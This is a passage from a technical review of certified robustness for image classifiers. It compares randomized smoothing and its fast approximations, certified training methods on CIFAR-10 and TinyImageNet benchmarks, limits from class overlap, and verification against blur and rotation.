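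Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network. The standard remedy, described in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder et al., 2026), is to replace p with a lower confidence limit called the Clopper–Pearson bound. This bound exceeds p with probability at most α, often set to 0.001. If the bound is one half or less, the system abstains.

The classifier must also handle heavy noise, since a σ of 0.5 corresponds to about 128 grey levels. On CIFAR-10 with this σ, Lin and colleagues certified 51.8% of images correctly at radius 0.25 with a network trained on noisy images, but only 4.8% with one trained without noise. Training with noise takes no more computation per step than ordinary training. A team can also skip this training by placing a denoiser in front of a pre-trained network, as Zargarbashi and colleagues did on ImageNet with a diffusion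 model and a large vision transformer. At radius 0.5 they certified 51.6% of images correctly, four percentage points more than with a smaller network trained on noise.

### How many noisy copies a radius needs

The best possible result is a unanimous vote. If the true share were p, all *n* copies would agree with probability pⁿ, so the lower limit on p after a unanimous vote is the value at which pⁿ = α:

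p_low = α^(1/n)

This puts a ceiling on the radius that no image can exceed. For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Ten times as many copies adds only 0.3 to 0.5. Raising σ lifts the ceiling in proportion but hides more of the picture.

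With 100,000 copies, Lin and colleagues needed 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites about 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an RTX 2080 Ti, or fewer than 800 images a day.

Proving a small radius can take far fewer copies. If all the copies get the same label, 14 are enough to prove a radius of 0.14. A system can therefore stop sampling as soon as it has enough evidence, provided that the statistical test accounts for repeated checking. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a method of this kind cut the CIFAR-10 time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, with certified accuracy at radius 0.25 almost unchanged at 51.2%. Early stopping is the first speed-up to try because it keeps a guarantee for each image.

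Hu and colleagues object that even a failure rate of 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies of each image. The first point is fair for a system that handles thousands of images a day. The second is weaker, because reducing the failure rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the logarithm of α, so twice as many copies give the same maximum certified radius.

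Smoothing also certifies a higher share of large photographs than Lipschitz networks do. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.08% of images correctly with 2,000 passes per image, while LipNeXt certified 41.2% with one pass.

### Faster smoothing and what it gives up

Laplace-bridged smoothing, from Lin and colleagues, replaces the noisy passes with a calculation. It approximates the network near the image by a linear function, calculates how the noise would spread the scores, and represents the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution. It then samples from that distribution, which is much faster than running the network. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots, the time per image for ResNet110 fell from 91.8 to 2.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the time for a smaller network fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds.

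Lin and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their claim that the method preserves formal guarantees. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires the winning class to hold at least 84% of the vote. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, their method reported such a share for the correct class on 81.1% of images. Actual voting with 100,000 copies, which measures the share to within a fraction of a percentage point, found it on 0.8%. If both figures come from the same network, as the description suggests, nearly all the extra certificates rest on vote shares that actual voting would not produce. The confidence limit covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, and a theorem covers part of the approximation when the scores vary little. Because neither covers the straight-line step, the method estimates robustness but does not prove it.

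RRISE, from Park and colleagues, trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from a single clean image. A one-time calibration on held-out images then finds an amount δ to subtract from the surrogate's top share q, and the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(q − δ). Certification takes one pass through the surrogate. On four datasets, the share of images that were certified and correct stayed within 0.84 points of the share achieved by voting with 10,000 noisy copies. Preparing the surrogate requires many noisy passes, so the method saves computation only after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

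These results use a confidence level of 75%, so the limit on p may be wrong for as many as one image in four. The guarantee also assumes that incoming images resemble the calibration images, an assumption that a new camera could break and an attacker can break on purpose. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and a tampered image might make it output a large radius. Moreover, the certificate applies to the vote, which would stay the same near the image, but the running system uses the surrogate's answer instead of holding the vote. RRISE is therefore better suited to measuring the robustness of untampered images than to screening hostile ones.

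The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues account for tampering. The operator runs full smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled images and notes which ones fail to get a certificate. The proxy approves an image if the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the proxy rarely approves the images that failed. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future images will be both approved and altered in a way that flips the prediction.

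For this guarantee to hold under attack, calibration must use a lower target approval rate on clean images. The smoothing formula limits how much a change of length r can raise the approval rate, so the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). At σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5, and 0.08% for r = 0.75. A rate as low as 0.08% can't be established with 500 images, which explains why the basic version certified nothing at r = 0.75.

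On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Checking an image takes one pass, but the label still comes from a vote of 50 copies, so the total is 51 passes, compared with 2,000 for full smoothing. If the system runs full smoothing whenever the proxy does not approve an image, the average rises to 829 passes. The 5% limit on wrong approvals applies to all images, so up to about 9% of the approved images could be wrongly approved, and the rate can be higher in a rare class such as cracked castings.

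### Euclidean and per-pixel radii

A Euclidean radius and a per-pixel radius describe perturbation sets of different shapes. If all *d* values of an image change by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√d. A Euclidean certificate of radius R therefore covers every per-pixel change up to

ε = R / √d

The square root of *d* is 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

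| Euclidean radius | Per-pixel guarantee, CIFAR-10 | Per-pixel guarantee, 224 × 224 colour |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 1.9 | 8.7/255 | 1.2/255 |

The Euclidean radius of 36/255 in the Lipschitz results guarantees robustness to a change of less than one grey level in every pixel on CIFAR-10, and less than a tenth of a grey level on a 224-by-224 photograph, even though the number is 18 times as large as 2/255. To guarantee 2/255 per pixel at 224 by 224, randomized smoothing would need a Euclidean radius of 3.04. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the classifier would have to give the same label to all of about 12 billion noisy copies of the image.

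Conversion in the other direction is just as unfavourable. A certificate for 2/255 per pixel guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 2/255, or 0.008, because a Euclidean attacker may put the whole change into one value. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 lets a single value move by 127 grey levels, so it covers some faults in individual sensor pixels that a per-pixel certificate of 2/255 excludes. However, it doesn't cover faint noise over the whole picture, which the per-pixel certificate does. At 224 by 224 pixels, random noise of one grey level has a Euclidean length of about 1.5, three times that radius.

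The conversion allows one rough comparison between Lipschitz networks and interval-based training. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 108/255 guarantees robustness to changes of 1.95/255 per pixel, almost the usual 2/255. With ordinary training data, the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 45.9% of images at this radius, fewer than the 50.1% that Kaulen and colleagues certified for MTL-IBP with a fast check. With generated images, BRONet reaches 54.5% and has higher standard accuracy than MTL-IBP (87.2% against 80.0%). These results make a Lipschitz network a serious option for a team that needs an immediate answer on small images, but they do not show which approach is better, because the extra data may explain much of BRONet's lead.

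Shrinking a photograph by averaging blocks of pixels changes the conversion. If each block is *k* pixels on a side, averaging reduces the Euclidean length of any change by a factor of at least *k*, so a radius of R on the small image covers *k* × R on the original. Reducing 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 makes *k* = 7, and a radius of 0.5 on the small image covers 3.5 on the large one. That is 2.3/255 per pixel, the same guarantee as on a CIFAR-10 image, but shrinking the image loses detail.

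## The gap between certified and standard accuracy

With ordinary training, CNN7 classifies 91.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When the network is trained with AD-CERT, the distillation method from Melis and colleagues, the verifier certifies 65.08% of them at radius 2/255, which is close to the best result for that network. Three losses make up the 26-point difference. Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 79.21%. AutoAttack then flips the prediction on another 10.82% of the test set. On another 3.31%, the attack fails, but the verifier finds no proof of robustness.

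The table splits the gap in this way for three benchmarks. The figures for ordinary training come from CTBENCH, by Mao and colleagues. The last three rows are in percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, ordinary training | 91.27% | 91.27% | 47.96% |
| Standard accuracy, AD-CERT | 79.21% | 53.69% | 40.06% |
| Attack accuracy, AD-CERT | 68.39% | 36.69% | 31.14% |
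| Certified accuracy, AD-CERT | 65.08% | 35.84% | 28.19% |
| Lost standard accuracy | 12.06 | 37.58 | 7.90 |
| Successful attacks | 10.82 | 17.00 | 8.92 |
| Missing proofs | 3.31 | 0.85 | 2.95 |

The loss in standard accuracy is a net figure, because the certified network may correctly classify some images that the ordinary one gets wrong. The other two losses are counts of particular images.

Most of the gap between AD-CERT's standard and certified accuracy comes from images that an attack can make the network misclassify, so no verifier can certify them. These images make up 77% of the gap at 2/255, 95% at 8/255 and 75% on TinyImageNet. More computing time for verification can't close the gap, because even a perfect verifier with unlimited time would raise certified accuracy from 65.08% to at most 68.39% at 2/255, and from 35.84% to at most 36.69% at 8/255.

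Proofs are rarely missing here because of how the networks were trained. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings, it withstood the attack on 69.97% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, but the verifier certified only 59.80%. The network therefore withstood the attack without a proof of robustness on about 10% of the images, three times the share for AD-CERT. In an adversarially trained network, the verifier can prove almost none of the robustness that attacks suggest. Certified training greatly reduces the number of missing proofs, but it also lowers standard accuracy.

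### What robustness costs and what the proof costs

AD-CERT's teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7, so comparing it with the student separates the standard accuracy lost to robustness alone from the accuracy lost to making that robustness provable. At 2/255, the teacher has a standard accuracy of 88.67%, 2.6 points below ordinary training, and the student loses another 9.5 points. On TinyImageNet, the teacher loses 1.2 points and the student another 6.7. At these small radii, provability accounts for about four fifths of the lost standard accuracy.

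At 8/255, robustness substantially reduces standard accuracy even without proofs. The teacher's standard accuracy is 73.55%, nearly 18 points below ordinary training, and the student loses another 20. How much of the total loss is due to robustness and how much to the proof depends on the teacher. Another adversarially trained CNN7 in the same paper reached 78.95% with slightly better attack accuracy. With that network as the reference, robustness would account for 12 points of the loss and the proof for 25.

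Two networks from CTBENCH illustrate the trade-off at 8/255. The one trained adversarially with PGD classifies 78.71% of unaltered images correctly and withstands attacks on 35.93%, while the one trained with SABR classifies 52.71% correctly and withstands attacks on 36.11%. The SABR network's robustness is proved for 35.34% of images, whereas a better attack could still lower the PGD network's figure. For an organisation that has no use for the proof, choosing SABR lowers standard accuracy by 26 points with almost no gain in tested robustness.

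### Results across methods

The next table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, for the main methods the benchmarks cover. "Retuned" marks results from Kaulen and colleagues' automated search for good settings. They list several networks per method, and the table shows one for each benchmark. The other IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP results are from CTBENCH. The last three rows come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

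| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
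| SABR, retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Part of the reported progress came from comparing new methods with badly tuned old ones. In the originally published results for MNIST at radius 0.3, plain IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best later method. When Mao and colleagues gave every method the same schedule, verifier and tuning effort, the difference shrank to 2.48%. They had also found faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation and fixed them for all methods.

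Kaulen and colleagues then found that CTBENCH had itself left some methods under-tuned. CROWN-IBP gained nearly nine points of standard accuracy and four of certified accuracy at 2/255, partly because they restored the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the bounded one. They also ran CROWN-IBP without loss fusion on CIFAR-10, so the two sets of results differ in more than tuning.

Tuning matters as much for the newest results. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% of images, 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, at almost the same standard accuracy. AD-CERT came out later and beat every earlier ReLU network in the AD-CERT paper's comparison, but that comparison used the CTBENCH figure for MTL-IBP rather than the retuned one.

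Certified accuracy has improved little at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP in 2018 reached about 32%. Retuned IBP now reaches 35.35% and AD-CERT 35.84%. Kaulen and colleagues ignore differences of up to half a point because random seeds can produce them, so the two methods are practically tied on certified accuracy, although AD-CERT's standard accuracy is 2.7 points higher. On MNIST at 0.3, retuned IBP certifies 94.00% and AD-CERT 93.98%.

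No single method is best in every setting. Kaulen and colleagues compared methods by their Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and better on one. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR produced the networks with the highest standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP produced those with the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods that they tuned had networks on the joint front, and the differences were small. A team can therefore choose among these methods mainly by training time and by which verifier it has the compute to run at run time.

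SortNet shows that the ceiling near 36% at 8/255 comes from a family of methods, not from the dataset. It builds on units that measure the largest difference between their inputs and a set of stored values. If no input changes by more than ε, the output of such a unit doesn't either. The final scores also change by at most ε, so a margin above 2ε certifies the prediction. SortNet is therefore a per-pixel counterpart to the Euclidean Lipschitz networks. It certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, 4.6 points more than AD-CERT, and has slightly higher standard accuracy. But its certified accuracy is eight points below AD-CERT's at 2/255 and ten points below on TinyImageNet, so it isn't a general solution.

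### Tuning on the test images

Nearly all these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their accuracy on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice "clearly problematic" but followed it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, setting aside a fifth of the training images for tuning and using the test images only at the end. At 2/255, every front from this second search was strictly worse than the one from tuning on the test set, and at 8/255 the same was true almost everywhere.

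The paper concludes that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. They surely did overestimate it, but the measured difference may combine a selection effect with the effect of training on fewer images. The description suggests that the networks in the cleaner experiment trained only on the remaining four fifths of the images. If so, they would have done worse even without any selection effect.

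A rough calculation suggests that luck adds at most a point or two to the best reported accuracy. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy near 64%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about half a point. If 300 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest would look about 1.4 points better than it is. Real settings differ in quality and make many of the same mistakes, so the effect of selection should be smaller. It could still explain many of the differences between neighbouring rows in the table, but not the gaps of 26 or 55 points between ordinary and certified accuracy.

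An organisation with its own images should split them into three sets, for training, tuning and final testing. It should then expect somewhat lower accuracy than the published figures, even if its task is as easy as the benchmark.

### Bounds that constrain the network too much

Training with interval bounds pushes a network towards weights for which those bounds are tight, which restricts what the network can compute. If this restriction causes the gap, relaxing it should improve accuracy, and at a radius of 2/255 it does. MTL-IBP relies on interval bounds far less than plain IBP, and in CTBENCH its standard accuracy is 11 points higher and its certified accuracy eight points higher. Mao and colleagues compared certified accuracy with tightness, a ratio that equals 1 when interval bounds are exact. At small radii, the ranking by certified accuracy was exactly the reverse of the ranking by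 tightness, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero.

At 8/255, relaxing the bounds helps much less. MTL-IBP gains about six points of standard accuracy over IBP but only 0.13 points of certified accuracy. Networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy, so a looser constraint no longer predicts a better network.

Theoretical results are mixed on whether interval bounds fundamentally limit the accuracy of certified networks. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), a study of how these bounds behave in recurrent networks, summarises the known results. Networks that interval analysis can certify are universal approximators, so interval bounds do not in principle rule out an accurate certified network, but other theorems show that interval certification has fundamental limits. The approximation result also guarantees only that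 a suitable network exists, not that gradient descent will find it.

Interval bounds can be loose even for the absolute value function, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, the true range is 0 to 1, but interval bounds give 0 to 2 because they allow both ReLUs to equal 1 at the same time. CROWN bounds the two ReLUs from above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1, so it recovers the true range. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that, for any convex, piecewise linear function of one variable, some ReLU network represents the function and has exact bounds under linear bounds of this kind. This does not hold for interval bounds.

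Linear bounds treat each ReLU separately. Other bounds consider groups of ReLUs together, which takes more computation, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even these can't give exact answers for all ReLU networks with several inputs. They call this a "universal convex barrier". The two ways round it are to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to the network, or to divide the input region into convex pieces and bound each one, which resembles branch and bound.

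These theorems limit what a verifier can prove without splitting the problem. In the final AD-CERT networks, missing proofs lower certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points, so the limit matters mainly through its effect on training. The adversarially trained networks, which were trained without bounds, show how large that effect can be. At 8/255, the best of those that Melis and colleagues used withstands attacks on 42.55% of images, under seven points more than AD-CERT certifies. At 2/255, the difference between the teacher's attack accuracy and AD-CERT's certified accuracy is also about seven points. So interval bounds explain much of the lost standard accuracy but only a small part of the missing robustness, since CNN7 trained without them is still vulnerable on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

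### Too little capacity or too little data

A robust classifier must correctly classify every input in a region around each image, which may take a larger network. The MNIST results are consistent with this. At radius 0.1, where CNN7 has more capacity than the task needs, MTL-IBP reaches 99.18% standard and 98.37% certified accuracy, compared with 99.50% standard accuracy for ordinary training.

The evidence that size is the main limit is weaker on CIFAR-10. The teacher and the student in AD-CERT have the same architecture, so CNN7 is large enough to reach 88.67% standard accuracy and 72.41% attack accuracy at 2/255. Its size can't explain why the student falls short of the teacher, unless a network needs more units to be provably robust than to be robust. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search at 2/255 with wider, narrower, deeper and shallower versions of CNN7. The wide version gave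 very good results across the range, but the standard version still supplied more than half of the joint front for SABR. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which may have put the wide network at a disadvantage.

Certified networks may also leave much of their capacity unused because training switches units off, in which case adding more units won't help much. Mao and colleagues measured the share of units that are active on an unaltered image, which was 43% for an ordinary MNIST network. At radius 0.1, MTL-IBP switched off more units than IBP but was more accurate, although they had expected better methods to keep more units active. At 0.3 it kept more of them active, and they suggest that a good method adapts this share to the task. None of the certified training methods did this on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius.

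The case for more data is stronger. Mao and colleagues trained networks with published settings and often found strong overfitting, with the networks doing much better on the training images than on new ones. Penalising large weights reduced it. In the clearest experiment, Lai and colleagues added generated images to the training data for their Lipschitz networks, which raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 108/255 by 12 points without enlarging the network. A shortage of data therefore explains a considerable part of the gap for those networks. Networks trained with interval bounds may gain less from extra data, since the bounds restrict them in other ways. The shortage matters most for hospitals and factories, most of which have far fewer labelled images than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set.

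Some images seem to be hard for every method. Mao and colleagues trained MNIST networks with six certified training methods at radius 0.3 and counted how many of the six could be certified on each of the 10,000 test images. All six succeeded on 9,180 images and all six failed on 452. If the networks had failed independently, all six would have succeeded on only 6,816 images, and all six would have failed on practically none. At least one network succeeded on 95.5% of images, only about 1.5 points more than the best single network. Combining several certified networks would therefore improve certified accuracy little, even if the system always selected the right network for each image.

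### Overlap between classes

If images of different classes are too similar, no training method can help. Suppose images a and b belong to different classes and differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value. Then no classifier can be certified correct on both at radius ε. To prove this, take the image halfway between them:

m = (a + b) / 2

|mᵢ − aᵢ| = |mᵢ − bᵢ| = |aᵢ − bᵢ| / 2 ≤ ε for every pixel value i

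The image m therefore lies in the perturbation sets of both a and b. A correct certificate for a proves that the classifier gives m the class of a, and a correct certificate for b proves that it gives m the class of b. A classifier gives each image only one class, so the two certificates can't both exist. This holds for any network, training method or verifier. If a test set contains *k* separate pairs of this kind, at least *k* of its images can't have a correct certificate.

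Such pairs are almost absent from the standard benchmarks. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image of another class, using the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.212 (54 grey levels) between two training images and 0.220 (56 levels) between a test image and a training image. The proof applies only to pairs at most 16 levels apart at radius 8/255, or four at 2/255. Exact duplicates with different labels are also rare. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on efficient image classification, reports none in CIFAR-10 and four among 40,000 TinyImageNet images.

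With distances this large, there must be a classifier that is robust on all the measured images. For example, a classifier could store every image and give a new picture the class of the closest stored image. A picture within 8/255 of a stored image is at least 46 grey levels away from every stored image of another class, so the classifier always labels it correctly. But this classifier has to know the test images in advance. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every image of other classes and still be closer to one of those than to the other images of its own class. Copying the label of the nearest training image then gives the wrong answer. Separation between classes therefore makes robust classification possible, but it can still be hard to learn from a limited number of examples.

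Training for robustness can also lower accuracy well before the training radius is large enough for perturbed examples from different classes to overlap. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a training radius below one fifth of the limit set by class separation. On simple two-dimensional data, the best radius was about twice that limit. The authors suspect that the high dimension of images explains the difference.

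Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that overlap does explain the gap. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class. They spread each image's label evenly over its perturbation set, prove that this can only raise the Bayes error, and use the resulting classes to calculate an upper limit on certified accuracy. For a two-dimensional dataset with known probabilities, the limit was 85.72%, and a certified network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they calculated a limit of 67.49%, which would put AD-CERT less than 2.5 points below the limit.

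The CIFAR-10 ceiling is doubtful because nobody knows the true probabilities of images. Zhang and Sun estimated them by replacing each image with a smooth bump and adding up the bumps. In 3,072 dimensions, with 5,000 training images per class, the overlap depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. Attack results also fit poorly with the ceiling, which is supposed to hold for every classifier. Melis and colleagues trained a CNN7 by distillation without any interval bounds, and it withstood AutoAttack on 73.62% of images at 2/255. If the ceiling is correct, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of images. That is possible, but a flawed estimate seems more likely.

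Zhang and Sun answer the objection about separation by arguing that photographs lose information, so some labels are bound to be uncertain. They note that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images that they relabelled. They are right that the measured distances don't rule out overlap, because random samples in thousands of dimensions lie far apart even when two classes overlap completely. But uncertain labels limit standard accuracy as well, and an ordinary CNN7 agrees with the official labels on 91.27% of images. Overlap may lower accuracy by a few points on CIFAR-10, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap at 2/255, and nobody has shown that it does at 8/255.

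The argument is stronger when the classes differ only faintly. Two pictures of the same casting might be identical except that a hairline crack darkens some pixels by four grey levels in one of them. At radius 2/255, no classifier can have correct certificates for both. If the crack darkens the pixels by only two levels, the cracked picture lies inside the perturbation set of the intact one, so a certificate for "sound" on the intact picture guarantees that the classifier misses the crack. A team should therefore keep the radius below half the contrast of the faintest defect its system must detect. A radius of 8/255 rules out correct certificates on both pictures for any crack with a contrast of 16 grey levels or less.

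## Certificates for blur, rotation and other camera effects

The per-pixel certificates in the previous sections cover small, independent changes to each pixel, but cameras and scanners seldom fail that way. When a camera shakes, drifts out of focus or sits at a slight angle, neighbouring pixels change together, often by far more than two grey levels. Melis and colleagues nevertheless used the customary per-pixel radii in 2026. An operator may reasonably question the value of a proof that covers only damage that rarely occurs.

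The image damage that does occur still causes current models to fail. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Under motion blur, they kept an average of 46% of their normal success rate, and the worst kept 2%. In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), strong blur cut the success rate of Gemini-3-Flash from 55.04% to 38.53%, while compression and partly covered images did less harm. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an attack that deliberately blurs the picture by using sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser.

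Pixel noise is relevant because someone who tampers with an image file can make such changes, but a team worried about a shaking camera needs a different perturbation set. Several groups have therefore tried to certify robustness to camera effects directly, using a formula for each effect.

### Blur as a single number

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The grid of weights is called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, write the kernel as a linear function of a strength z, which runs from 0 (no blur) to 1 (full blur). For a horizontal motion blur over three pixels, this gives

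K(z) = A·z + B, with A = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) and B = (0, 1, 0)

At z = 0 the kernel is (0, 1, 0), which leaves the image unchanged. At z = 1 it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a simple average. The weights add up to 1 at every strength, so the image keeps its brightness.

Suppose a row of pixels crosses a hairline crack in a bright casting, with values (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), and the metal beyond both ends is also 0.8. Applying A to this row gives (0, −0.2, 0.4, −0.2, 0), and applying B gives the row itself. The blurred row is therefore

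(0.8, 0.8 − 0.2z, 0.2 + 0.4z, 0.8 − 0.2z, 0.8)

At full strength, the crack and its two neighbours all have the value 0.6.

Brückner and Lomuscio put this formula in front of the network as an extra linear layer. Its only input is z and its outputs are the pixels, so the verifier has one unknown to search over instead of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The original network stays the same, and a standard verifier can handle the combined network.

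Splitting works very well when there is only one unknown, such as the blur strength z. For example, a classifier might add up how far the three middle pixels fall below 0.8 and predict "crack" if the total exceeds 0.3. Blur spreads the darkness without removing any, so the total is 0.6 at every strength and the true margin is always 0.3. Interval bounds treat each pixel separately, so they combine neighbours at 0.8, which occur only at z = 0, with a centre at 0.6, which occurs only at z = 1, and give a margin of −0.1. If the verifier splits the range at z = 0.5, the margin is at least 0.1 in each half, which proves the prediction stable. If thousands of pixels could vary independently, halving the range of one would barely tighten the bounds.

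The example also quantifies the objection to pixel noise. The crack pixel changes by 0.4z, so a certificate at 2/255 covers this blur only up to a strength of about 0.02. Covering the full blur would require a radius of 0.4, or 102 grey levels. But the cracked row differs from an intact one in a single pixel, by 0.6, which is less than twice that radius. By the overlap argument in the previous section, no classifier could have correct certificates for both rows at that radius.

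### How many blurred images a verifier can certify

Brückner and Lomuscio tested kernels of 3 to 9 pixels on several networks, including a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, apparently with ordinary training. The table shows how many of 50 correctly classified images the verifier certified for every strength from zero up to the stated limit. Box blur averages the pixels in a square, the angles give the direction of the motion blur, and sharpening exaggerates the differences between neighbouring pixels.

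| Kernel size | Strength up to | Box blur | Motion 0° | Motion 45° | Motion 90° | Motion 135° | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 32 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 | 46 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 22 | 30 | 26 | 34 | 23 | 43 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 45 | 46 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 40 |

The verifier settled all of these cases within its 30-minute limit, either certifying the image or finding a blurred version that the network gets wrong. For per-pixel noise at 2/255, by contrast, the verifier can prove almost nothing about a network trained without bounds, even if the network is robust.

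Certification also depends on the direction of the blur. On three small MNIST networks, 36 of 45 cases were certified against a full-strength nine-pixel blur at 90°, but only 13 at 135°. A team that knows which way its camera or parts move can check that direction first.

An earlier method, by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, is meant to cover every blur of a given size at once. It lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. In the casting example, all three middle pixels could be 0.8, so the set around the cracked row includes a row with no crack. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran this method on their networks, it certified none of 197 cases, even with three-pixel kernels.

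The new method is still slow on larger networks. If the published times are totals in seconds, as they appear to be, each ResNet18 image took between 75 and 300 seconds on a server with a 28-core processor, compared with about two seconds for the MNIST networks. That is fast enough for testing a model before release but too slow for most systems that must check images as they arrive.

*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) goes further and trains networks to withstand such blurs, because slight blur from a shaking camera can make a vision system fail in a critical application. The ResNet18 results suggest that such training could help most with long kernels. For motion blur at full strength, the verifier certified 70% to 84% of the correctly classified images with a three-pixel kernel, but only 34% to 42% with a nine-pixel kernel. It found a misclassified blurred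 version of each remaining image, so only a different network could raise these figures.

### A blurred image cannot vouch for the sharp one

Run-time certification against pixel noise works because the perturbation set of the arriving image contains the original. Blur lacks this symmetry, because the perturbation set of a blurred image contains only blurrier images, not the sharp original.

In the casting example, the three middle pixels of a fully blurred row are all 0.6. More blurring cannot restore the crack pixel's original 0.2, so a certificate for this row does not show how the network would have classified the sharp one. Letting z go below zero, which sharpens the image, helps only a little. After a blur of strength 0.1, a strength of −0.1 restores the crack pixel to 0.204, but after a full blur, a strength of −1 leaves it at 0.6.

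Blur certificates are more useful before deployment than at run time. A team can take sharp, labelled images and measure the share that the network is certified to classify correctly at every blur strength up to a limit. This estimates how well the system will cope with blur, provided the new images resemble the test images. At run time, a certificate shows only that additional blur, up to the limit, would not change the prediction, which may still help to flag borderline cases.

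### Training for rotation

A rotation also has a single parameter, its angle, but the pixels don't depend on it linearly. To rotate an image, software works out where each new pixel came from in the original and blends the four pixels around that point. As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc and passes from one group of four pixels to the next. The new pixel's value therefore follows a curve with kinks, which a verifier has to enclose within simpler bounds.

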